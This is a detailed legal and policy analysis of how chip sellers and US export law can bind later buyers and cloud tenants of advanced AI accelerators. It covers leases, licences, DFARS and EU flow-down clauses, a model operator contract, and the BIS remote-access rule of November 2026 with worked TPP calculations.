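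American commercial law makes two relevant exceptions. If the lessee is a dealer in goods of that kind, someone who buys from it in the ordinary course of business can take the goods free of the lease, so leasing to a distributor that also sells servers would be risky. Courts also treat a "lease" as a sale on credit if the lessee can't cancel it and it lasts for the equipment's whole useful life, or if the lessee can buy the equipment at the end for a token sum. To avoid this, Nvidia would need the right to take its chips back while they were still worth something.

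Leasing would also greatly change how the industry pays for chips. On a five-year lease with equal payments, Nvidia would collect about a fifth of the total in the first year. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions of dollars against chips they own, and they could not pledge chips that belonged to Nvidia. Antitrust law is another obstacle. IBM once leased its tabulating machines instead of selling them and made lessees use IBM's punch cards. The Supreme Court struck down the punch-card requirement in 1936, and a 1956 settlement required IBM to offer its machines for sale.

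Software licences may be a more practical way to bind later buyers. An H100 is of little use without Nvidia's drivers and programming tools, which come under a licence that each new user has to accept. A third buyer that agreed to no conditions when it bought the chip therefore still agrees to the licence's terms when it installs the software. Nvidia has used a similar approach with its GeForce gaming cards, whose driver licence has barred most use in data centres, although patent law does not stop a buyer from putting the cards there.

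A software licence is still weaker than it looks. In a 2010 case about a program that played the game *World of Warcraft* automatically, a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something copyright covers, such as copying. A duty to report large training runs would probably fail that test, leaving Nvidia with an ordinary contract claim. Old versions of the software also keep working unless the seller has built in an expiry date, and a smuggler is unlikely to obey the licence. Technical locks give people a reason to find ways around them, as Lexmark learned from its microchip.

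| Route | Whom it binds | What ends it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of contracts | Each buyer that signs | One resale without the clause | The party that received the promise, and the original seller if the contract names it as a beneficiary |
| Lease with retained title | The lessee, and usually anyone who gets the chip from it | The end of the lease, a sale to the lessee, or a dealer's sale in the ordinary course of business | The owner, for breach or for the chip's return |
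| Software licence | Each user that accepts it | Expiry or termination; in practice, a substitute or an old copy | The software's owner, in contract and sometimes in copyright |
| Statute or export licence | Anyone the law covers, including later holders | Repeal, or a change in the rule or licence | The government |

### How American export law follows a chip abroad

Export law applies whether or not the owner has signed anything. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover American-made items anywhere in the world (section 734.3), so an operator in Jakarta may need a licence to sell a used server to a buyer in Hanoi (a reexport) or elsewhere in Jakarta (an in-country transfer, under section 734.16), even if its own contract allows the sale.

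Most accelerators come from factories in Taiwan, and some never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule brings them under American law. The rule covers certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The version for advanced chips is in section 734.9(h). Chip designers and foundries depend heavily on American design software and tools, so the rule covers nearly every leading accelerator. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the wider family of rules. When BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)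 notes.

Foreign products that merely contain American parts are usually exempt from the EAR if those parts make up no more than a set share of the product's value, normally 25 percent. The November 2026 rule removes this exemption for the data-centre uses it restricts, so an operator can't avoid the rule by buying Nvidia processors inside a server built in Europe.

An export licence can also carry conditions written for one deal. Section 750.7(d) requires the licensee to tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and to get their written acknowledgement when the licence calls for it. If a licence for H200s requires the Chinese recipient to maintain certain security procedures, the exporter must pass that condition on. A recipient that ignores it violates the EAR, even if its contract with the exporter contains no security terms.

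Many chips are shipped without a licence, so there are no licence conditions to pass on. For most controlled goods, the exporter must still state on the invoice that American law limits resale and transfer. The November 2026 rule adds a more specific notice for advanced chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must tell recipients that providing large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must get it.

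Notice matters because many export-control duties depend on what a person knew. Under section 736.2(b)(10), nobody may buy, sell, store, use or service an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. The third buyer, who would escape a contract claim, is therefore still in legal trouble if it asked no questions about a suspiciously low price and missing serial numbers.

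Export law has its own limits. A seller can't sue under it and has to persuade the government to act. It is also poorly suited to safety terms. BIS can attach conditions to a licence for reasons of national security or foreign policy, which might cover a requirement to report a large training run. But a chip that goes from Taiwan to a data centre in Texas and stays there needs no American export licence, so BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. Requiring later owners inside the United States to test their models would take a different statute.

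### Whether renting out a chip counts as a transfer

When an operator in Malaysia rents computing power to a company in Shanghai, the chip stays in its rack. BIS long treated such rentals as outside its rules. It said so in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user.

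BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changes that position by regulating the hardware behind the service. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will supply a significant volume of computing power to restricted-country companies, and BIS counts a later switch to that use as an in-country transfer.

The best argument for BIS comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the EAR. Like the EAR, the Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. Congress therefore gave BIS some power over how a chip is used abroad as well as where it goes.

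But BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the statute, and says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale sees as evidence of a split within the government.

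BIS has a stronger legal claim at the time of export, since refusing to let a chip leave because of what the buyer plans to do with it is ordinary export control. Its claim is weaker against a foreign operator that imported its chips legally, has always rented them out and then takes on a new tenant. The operator can say that the chips' end use is still cloud rental.

Since 2023, BIS rules have required a licence for advanced chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now claims that this requirement has always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that a widespread business had been illegal for three years without the companies in it knowing. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments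 "significant but contestable". BIS's own guidance of 31 May 2026 appears to weaken the agency's claim. According to CM Trade Law (2026), it did not require genuine data centre operators acting consistently with the EAR to stop using the chips they had.

A court might not settle the matter for a long time. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review of agency rules. An operator would have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or wait for a penalty case and raise the point in its defence. If a court reached the question, it would interpret the statute for itself, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear statutes.

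Even if BIS wins, the new rule doesn't by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia because, as National Law Review explains, an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the US House of Representatives passed, would close that hole by adding remote access to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers that the 2018 Act lets the government control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The location of the data centre doesn't matter. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill also covers those who provide the access, so an operator could be liable along with its tenant.

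The bill gives BIS a power and leaves the details to later regulations. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of its plans but would not need their approval. The bill also doesn't set up the identity checks an operator would need to know whom it was serving. A contributor from the think tank CNAS argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* that the Act can't succeed without such checks. The article gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only when Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

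The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Four senators, two from each party, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, explains that they did so because the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and as of early December 2026 it had not become law. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

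A different bill, the AI Overwatch Act, may become law first. It contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies to advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to put it into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one has a good chance of passing, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

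*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also encouraged Congress to give the new BIS rule statutory authorisation, in a statement on 30 November that said the company would implement the rule. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure over Chinese access to its chips, so it had little to lose by saying so. It also has a commercial reason to want certainty. It has to decide now which operators it can supply, and if a court later threw out part of the rule, it would have turned away customers for nothing.

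### When the buyer's own law disagrees

Courts in other countries can refuse to apply American law. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, withheld seismic instruments that a French customer had bought for delivery to the Soviet Union, and a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them. Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid several companies from obeying the American ban, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

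In 2021 China issued rules that allow its Commerce Ministry to forbid compliance with foreign laws the ministry considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year, lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out discriminatory measures against them. Whether American chip controls count as such measures is open to argument, but an international cloud company with assets in China would still have to consider the risk before dropping a Chinese tenant to satisfy an American condition.

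Conflicts with European law are likely to be narrower. EU competition law restricts private bans on resale between member states, so a seller there is safer tying its ban to a specific export-control duty than forbidding all resale. Under EU data protection rules, records that name a tenant's directors and owners are personal data, so an operator needs a lawful basis to send them to a chip seller or an American agency.

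Local law can also support the condition. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. A Malaysian operator that secretly ships its servers on to China may therefore break Malaysian law as well as the EAR, and local customs officers can stop the shipment at the port.

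## Writing the clause and passing it from buyer to buyer

A chip seller that relies on contracts needs every buyer to include the seller's terms in any resale. American defence contractors have had to pass on cybersecurity terms for about a decade, long enough for auditors and courts to find the weak points. Since 2024, European exporters have had to include a ban on resale to Russia in certain contracts. The European ban is closer to what a chip seller needs, because it covers where goods go after the sale.

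### Cybersecurity terms in US defence subcontracts

A fighter jet contains parts from many small workshops, and each workshop needs technical drawings that a foreign spy would like to have. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, protects the drawings through clause 252.204-7012 of its purchasing rules, the DFARS. The clause applies to "covered defense information", which means unclassified technical data and other material that needs protection. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires a contractor that holds such information to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements.

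The contractor must put the 7012 clause into a subcontract if the supplier's work will involve covered defence information, or if the supplier provides support that the government has designated as critical to moving or sustaining its forces. Small suppliers are not exempt. A company that sells ordinary bolts from a catalogue usually doesn't need the clause, because it never needs the drawings. The department also leaves the clause out of its own contracts solely for off-the-shelf goods, under a rule in the Federal Register (2016). The contractor decides whether the information it hands over still needs protection, and asks the government if unsure.

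The contractor has to copy the clause "without alteration, except to identify the parties". The copied text includes the order to copy it, so a machine shop that sends a drawing to a heat-treatment firm must bind that firm too, and so on through any number of tiers. A contractor that stores protected data with a cloud company must instead make sure that the company meets security requirements "equivalent" to a government baseline and accepts the duties on reporting and evidence. The department presumably saw that a cloud company with thousands of customers would not sign each one's paperwork.

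A supplier at any tier that discovers a cyber incident reports it to the department within 72 hours. It gives its customer only the report number, so the customer learns that an incident occurred without seeing the supplier's network or its other clients' business. The supplier also preserves copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and lets the department examine them on request.

A companion clause, DFARS 252.204-7020, covers checking. It is now numbered 252.240-7997, according to Summit 7's *The End of SPRS Scores (Sort Of)*, and requires contractors to pass on only "the substance" of its terms. A contractor may not award a covered subcontract unless the supplier has assessed itself against the standard within the past three years. The Department of Defense labels its confidence in such a self-assessment "Low", and government assessors can enter the supplier's premises to check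 more closely. The supplier's score goes into a database that only the department and the supplier can consult, so the contractor has to rely on the supplier to report it accurately.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to improve on this by using independent assessors. Contractors would have to require the right certification level of each supplier and ensure that the supplier affirmed its compliance before getting the work and every year afterwards. Third-party assessments were due to begin in November 2026, but the department suspended them in July and on 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove them from contracts, as Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports. The 7012 duties and the self-assessments remain, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition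 Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

Cost was the main reason. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, the department uses Small Business Administration figures that put each certification at $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The gap is smaller than the complaints about assessors suggest, so most of the expense seems to come from meeting the standard and documenting it.

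Small contractors also complain that they can't tell what the terms cover. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes a House hearing in November 2026 at which witnesses said that officials mark too much information as sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machine shop in Georgia, explained that a heat-treatment firm needs the whole engineering drawing, and that her company may lose such suppliers if they can't meet the requirements. But with AI hardware, anyone can look up whether a chip exceeds a TPP threshold, so a buyer has no excuse for being unsure whether the clause applies.

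Changes to the terms reach subcontractors slowly. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey that the assessment firm Redspin ran after the suspension. In it, 76.6 percent of subcontractors had heard nothing about the suspension from the companies above them, and only 10.6 percent said those companies had paused their own requirements. Redspin sells the assessments that the department suspended, so its finding that most companies still value them should be treated with caution. It has less reason to exaggerate how many subcontractors had heard nothing.

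### What audits and lawsuits found

In October 2021 the contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110 against the security standard, on which the lowest possible score is minus 203. Government assessors scored it at minus 170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). LOGZONE settled without admitting liability. No insider had reported the company, and Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* traces the case directly to the government's audit.

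Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company further down the chain, made parts for defence contractors, and the government alleged that it had failed to protect the drawings. According to Mondaq's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*, the case covered nine purchase orders and began with a former quality-control manager, who will receive $65,000 of the settlement. The manager had sued in August 2022 under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what it recovers.

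Swiss Automation billed its customers, who billed the government. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* therefore describes the company as having caused false claims, and on that theory the government could use the False Claims Act to pursue a supplier with which it had no contract. A chip seller has no similar statute to help enforce its terms. An operator that breaks a promise about tenants usually isn't being paid by the government, so the Act would not apply.

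An auditor caught LOGZONE and an employee caught Swiss Automation. No customer found the problem in either account, although Swiss Automation's customers had a duty to put the clause into their orders. Two settlements are too few to show how common false assessments are, but they show that a company can have a signed clause and a recorded score for years while its security falls far short of both.

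### The EU's ban on re-export to Russia

Article 12g of EU Regulation 833/2014, adopted in December 2023, requires exporters to forbid their buyers from re-exporting certain goods to Russia. It binds EU companies and foreign companies that export from the EU, as Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on No Re-Export to Russia clauses* (2024) explains. The goods are aviation items, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", a list of things that Russia's weapons makers need, including processors and memory chips.

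According to the European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), exporters can leave the ban out of contracts with buyers in 11 partner countries: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Iceland. These countries have their own sanctions, which presumably explains the exemption. Since June 2024, exporters can also omit the ban from contracts with foreign public authorities, but they must tell their own government about those contracts. A parallel rule covers Belarus, according to Arthur Cox's *Aviation*.

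The Commission published model wording, which exporters may use or replace with their own. Under the model, the buyer does the following:

- promises not to sell or re-export the goods, directly or indirectly, to Russia or for use there;
- makes its best efforts to stop resellers from defeating that promise;
- runs a monitoring system to detect resellers who do;
- accepts that the seller may end the contract and claim a penalty if the buyer breaks any of these promises;
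- tells the seller at once about problems, and answers its questions about compliance within two weeks.

The model clause doesn't require the buyer to copy the ban into its own sales contracts. Earlier Commission advice, from April 2022, was stricter, suggesting that buyers promise not to resell to anyone who had not made the same commitment. A "best efforts" duty is easier for a distributor to accept, but also easier to claim to have met, since a distributor that emailed its resellers a reminder can argue that it tried.

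Each contract must include "adequate remedies", which the Commission describes as reasonably strong and meant to deter. Its examples are ending the contract and charging a penalty, and its model clause leaves the penalty percentage blank. Reed Smith's *Compliance is achievable* notes that this leaves room for interpretation. Baker Tilly, a German advisory firm, reads the guidance as calling for both a right to terminate and a noticeable penalty.

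A buyer in Dubai or Istanbul may have good reasons to refuse the clause. Its own law may let it sell to Russia, and signing would mean giving up those customers and paying for monitoring. Baker McKenzie's *Deadline to implement No Russia clause under the EU's 12th package* warned exporters to expect difficulty with buyers whom EU sanctions don't bind. The Commission says exporters should not sell to such buyers unless they sign. Reed Smith expected the freedom to choose the clause's wording to make agreement easier.

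This gives an exporter a strong reason to get the buyer's signature but much less reason to check whether the buyer complies. If the exporter discovers a breach, it must report its customer to the national authorities and will probably lose the business. Some exporters have plainly used the ready-made text. *No Russia No Belarus clause*, from the German ceramics business of the Japanese company Kyocera, repeats the Commission's wording and still contains the bracketed placeholders for the parties.

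Nobody has shown that the clause reduced diversion. The Commission claims in its guidance that the clause has a deterrent effect, but gives no figures. Any effect would be hard to isolate because other pressure on the same trade grew at the same time. In the week that the EU adopted Article 12g, the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers. A distributor that stopped selling to Russia in early 2024 may have done so more out of worry about its bank than about its contract.

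### A clause for selling servers to an operator

In the US, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already suggests that sellers of AI chips get each customer to attest that it will comply with the EAR and pass the requirements on to its own customers. A cloud company would also attest that it isn't renting out chips to train AI models for companies from restricted countries. BIS leaves the wording of these attestations to the companies. It recommends site visits or independent auditors to confirm what a data centre has attested, and treats unwillingness to attest as a possible red flag.

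Suppose a server maker is selling 500 servers, containing 4,000 H100s in total, to an operator in Jakarta. The clause below borrows from both working models. The "Agency" is BIS, the "Designer" is Nvidia, and a full contract would define the remaining terms in its schedules.

> 1. The Operator shall keep the Servers at the Site. It shall not let a Barred Party have a Server or use a Server's computing power, directly or through anyone else. A Barred Party is anyone for whom the laws in Schedule A require a licence that has not been granted.

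This is the main diversion term. It covers computing power as well as hardware because a ban on resale alone would not cover rental. The definition refers to named laws, so it stays up to date without the parties having to sign again. But the operator has to follow changes in American law, and the Redspin survey suggests that its supplier may not tell it about them.

> 2. The Operator may transfer a Server only to a person who has signed this clause, changed only to name the new parties and Site. The Operator may give a Tenant access only under the Tenant Terms in Schedule B. A Tenant that sublets access must first bind its customer to the same Terms.

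Everyone who receives a server accepts identically worded terms, as under the 7012 clause. Identical wording is easy to check because anyone can compare two documents, while someone would have to judge whether different wording was equivalent. Tenants get a separate fixed text, since half of the operator's duties would make no sense for them. The server terms apply through any number of tiers. For computing power, the chain stops at the last party that can run its own programs on the chips, because otherwise every user of a tenant's chatbot would have to sign.

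> 3. Paragraph 1 applies to every Tenant. The identity and reporting duties in Schedule B apply once a Tenant and its affiliates control chips with an aggregate TPP above 1 million.

The threshold equals about 63 H100s. A tenant just below it would need roughly two and a half years at peak 8-bit speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, so sparing small companies the paperwork adds little safety risk. The greater risk is diversion. A barred company could rent 50 chips from each of several operators, or use front companies with no visible common owner to rent 50 each from a single operator. A seller more worried about diversion would lower the threshold or apply the clause to every tenant.

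> 4. The Operator shall keep serial numbers, access logs and Tenant records for five years. The Agency and an Independent Auditor may inspect these records and the Site on three working days' notice. The Auditor shall tell the Seller only whether the Operator complies, and may give Tenants' names only to the Agency.

The EAR likewise requires companies to keep export records for five years. The Commission's model lets a seller ask questions but not enter the building, while the defence rules let government assessors in at every tier. The clause follows the defence rules but adds an auditor, because a private contract doesn't allow BIS to inspect a site in Jakarta if Indonesia objects.

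Operators have a legitimate reason to hide their customer lists from suppliers, because Nvidia sells its own cloud services and a server maker may supply the operator's competitors. Sending the names only to the Agency would work like the 7012 clause, under which the government gets the report and the customer gets only a report number. Schedule B would also have to include a notice to tenants about the disclosure, and local privacy law might limit what operators can disclose.

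> 5. Within 72 hours of finding signs of a breach, the Operator shall report them to the Agency, suspend the access or transfer concerned and preserve the records. It shall give the Seller the report number and any affected serial numbers.

The duty begins with signs of a breach, because an operator that had to report only proven breaches could avoid the duty by not investigating. The Tenant Terms have to permit suspension, or the operator would break one contract by obeying another. Because a mistaken suspension could interrupt a training run that is weeks along, the terms should also give the tenant a quick review and let it keep its data during the review.

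> 6. While a breach continues, the Seller shall not deliver further Servers, parts or support. The Designer and the Seller may each enforce this clause, and the Operator shall pay the sum in Schedule C for a breach.

The European model entitles the seller to end the contract, but the seller may still overlook a breach by its largest customer. This clause requires the seller to stop supplying, but the operator will never sue to enforce that duty. That is one reason to name the Designer, which can enforce the duty against the server maker and can withhold its own supply.

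> 7. These duties last for as long as the Operator has the Servers, even if this contract ends. The Operator may pledge a Server only to a lender that agrees to sell it only to a person who has signed this clause.

Without the first sentence, an operator could escape its duties by ending the contract. Insolvency is harder to draft for. American bankruptcy law generally refuses to enforce a term that ends a contract because one side has gone bankrupt. It also lets the trustee reject an unfinished contract, which would leave the seller with a damages claim against a company that has no money. A promise from the lender survives the operator's bankruptcy, and it would cover the chips that neoclouds have pledged for their loans. If a liquidator sells servers that were not pledged to anyone, the original seller may have only export law to rely on.

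> 8. The Operator shall report to the body in Schedule D any training run on the Servers that exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

This is the only safety term, and it is separate so that the parties can change or drop it without weakening the rest. The 4,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days at peak 8-bit speed. If a tenant split the run between several operators, each operator would need the tenant's declaration to know the run's full size. The term doesn't require anyone to test the resulting model.

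### The same duties for a server maker, an operator and a tenant

The server maker in this example would have signed a similar clause when it bought the accelerators from Nvidia. A duty to keep the chips at one site would be useless because it has them for only a few weeks, so it would promise to deliver them to a named operator. The operator's version is the one above. The tenant's version has to change most, because a tenant never possesses the chips.

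| Duty | Server maker | Operator | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep barred parties out | Sell only to the named operator | Refuse them both servers and access | Do not work for them, share accounts with them or sublet to them |
| Location | Deliver to the agreed address | Keep the servers at the declared site | No duty over the chips; disclose where its users are |
| Records | Serial numbers and delivery papers | Serial numbers, tenants and chip-hours | Account users, purpose and subtenants |
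| Inspection | Warehouse and sales records | Data centre, logs and contracts | Company documents and answers to questions |
| After a warning sign | Hold undelivered servers | Suspend the account | Cut off the subtenant |
| Safety reporting | None | Report large runs it can detect | Declare large runs, including parts run elsewhere |
| How long it lasts | Until the operator has signed and taken delivery | As long as it has the servers | Beyond the rental, for models trained on the chips |

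The last row shows the biggest difference. Recovering a server takes it away from a dishonest buyer, but closing a dishonest tenant's account leaves the tenant with the model it trained there. Terms that end with the rental would let a tenant in Singapore train a model, close its account and send the weights to a barred laboratory the next day. The Tenant Terms should therefore forbid tenants from training a model for a barred party and from handing one over after the rental ends. The second ban is very hard to enforce because the operator can't see what a former tenant does with the weights.

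Existing rental contracts often lack such terms. The BIS rule of November 2026 includes its own duty to notify recipients of chips. After the rule, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warned that operators may have to amend their contracts with tenants, and that tenants may have to amend the terms they offer their own customers.

### How terms get lost on the way down

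Large buyers often impose flow-down clauses in bulk. VSE Corporation's *FAR and DFARS Flowdown Clauses for Purchase Orders Issued Under Federal Contracts* (2020) incorporates federal clauses by reference "where applicable", as if they were printed in full, so the supplier has to look them up and work out which ones apply. Mercury Systems' *Flowdown Provisions for Commercial Items* adds a general instruction to change the parties' names in the listed clauses as needed. A company with a legal department can do this work, but a small one will probably sign without checking.

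One remedy is to ask for facts instead of assurances. An operator can sign a statement that it "complies with all applicable export laws" without checking anything. Listing its 20 largest tenants, their parent companies and the serial numbers in each hall takes some work, and an auditor can disprove a false list. LOGZONE's assessment was easy to disprove because the company had given a specific number.

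Terms can also weaken each time a company rewrites them. Nvidia might forbid a server maker to supply computing power, "directly or indirectly", to any company with a Chinese parent. The server maker's standard contract might tell the operator to obey American export law, and the operator's terms of service might tell tenants to follow "applicable law". A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen could read that, check Singapore's law and conclude in good faith that it was allowed to rent the computing power. This could happen without any company in the chain lying or leaving out the subject. A fixed text for tenants prevents this if somebody compares the signed copies with the original.

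It is harder to find a party with both the right and the motive to check. The operator can see who its tenants are but earns money from all of them, and the server maker wants the operator's next order, so neither has much motive. A rival operator would want to expose a cheat but has no access to the cheat's records. BIS has the motive and some of the powers, but few staff abroad. An auditor could do the checking, though one that the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

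The Agency could choose the auditor while the operator pays. The expense that caused the Pentagon's assessments to fail would matter much less here. At roughly $300,000 a server, the Jakarta order costs $150 million. Even the Small Business Administration's figure of $593,800, which covers far more than an auditor's visit, would add only about 0.4 percent to that cost.

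## Screening the customer's customer under the US rule of November 2026

A contract like the one for the Jakarta operator binds only companies that choose to sign it. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put part of that arrangement into American export law with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule requires companies that ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre to find out who rents the chips. The shipper needs a licence if too much of the computing power will go to restricted-country companies, such as those with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

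The rule's conditions on computing power are diversion terms. None of them requires anyone to test a model or report a training run.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of October 2023 stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips without a licence, whether for use in China or abroad, but renting them still appeared to be legal. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the imported chips were probably also smuggled into China.

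In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS said the rule burdened industry and strained relations with countries the rule put in a second tier. Until it had a replacement, BIS relied on three guidance documents. The first, the guidance on diversion, suggested that sellers get attestations from buyers and look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for several thousand H100s. In the second, BIS warned that a seller might need a licence to supply a cloud company if the seller knew the company would train AI models for a Chinese military or weapons programme. The third dealt with Huawei's AI chips.

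Dropping the Diffusion Rule made it unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement for restricted-country companies still applied. The rule had moved that requirement from section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to section 742.6, so exporters could argue that it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that BIS rejected this argument in guidance of 31 May 2026. It was still "less settled", in WilmerHale's phrase, whether an operator could rent chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work.

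### Counting a tenant's chips

Section 744.24, which the November rule added to the EAR, covers exports, reexports and transfers of advanced chips and servers that contain them. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the items are going to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) "to or for" restricted-country companies. No licence exceptions apply, but BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

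Suppose an operator in Osaka rents 600 H100s to a company with its headquarters in Shanghai. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200

The operator is below the limit. The Shanghai company then rents another 200 H100s at the operator's site in Tokyo, which is linked to the one in Osaka:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600

This is above the limit, so a server maker that knows about the arrangement needs a licence for its next shipment. The operator also needs one before it provides the extra 200 chips.

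It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. According to National Law Review, it takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which fit in five 72-chip racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. However, that allowance applied to chip shipments, whereas the new limit applies to the access an operator gives restricted-country companies.

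The limit is low for a cloud company but still allows a lot of computation. A Chinese company with 757 H100s could perform up to about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at peak 8-bit speed, more than double the outside estimate for GPT-4's training. In practice it would perform far fewer, but it could still train a substantial model. Because TPP measures speed, a tenant that rents 800 H100s exceeds the limit whether it keeps them for a weekend or for three years.

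Sites count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster notes that digital links are enough, and suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Many of a large cloud company's sites may well count as one, because moving work between sites is part of what it sells.

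A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, 7,000 in all, without any of the ten exceeding the limit. The chips would be more useful for running finished models than for training one large model, which needs very fast connections between chips. If the company joined the sites to train a single model, they might become linked data centres. If BIS discovers such a scheme, it can also tell a supplier that particular shipments need a licence.

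It is less clear whether an operator must add together the chips that several Chinese tenants rent. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that restricted-country "companies" receive at a data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger as access for "a" restricted-country company. If two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 400 H100s at the same Osaka data centre, the operator is over the limit on WilmerHale's description but under it on Katten's, so a cautious operator would add the two together.

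The wording may also affect tenants with no connection to China. The supplier needs a licence if its goods are going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" the restricted access. Read literally, this covers every new advanced chip for that data centre, including those for a Japanese university. An operator that accepted one Chinese tenant would then risk delays to its whole expansion.

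### Tenants that work for a Chinese company

A Chinese company need not rent chips itself to benefit from them, so the rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble to the rule extends the requirement to a tenant from elsewhere that trains AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

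In the Osaka example, suppose the Shanghai company still has only its original 600 H100s. It then pays a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners to train a model on another 300 H100s there. The start-up's chips provide 4,749,600 TPP, and the total for the Shanghai company becomes:

900 × 15,832 = 14,248,800

The operator has exceeded the limit even though it rents only 600 chips to a Chinese company.

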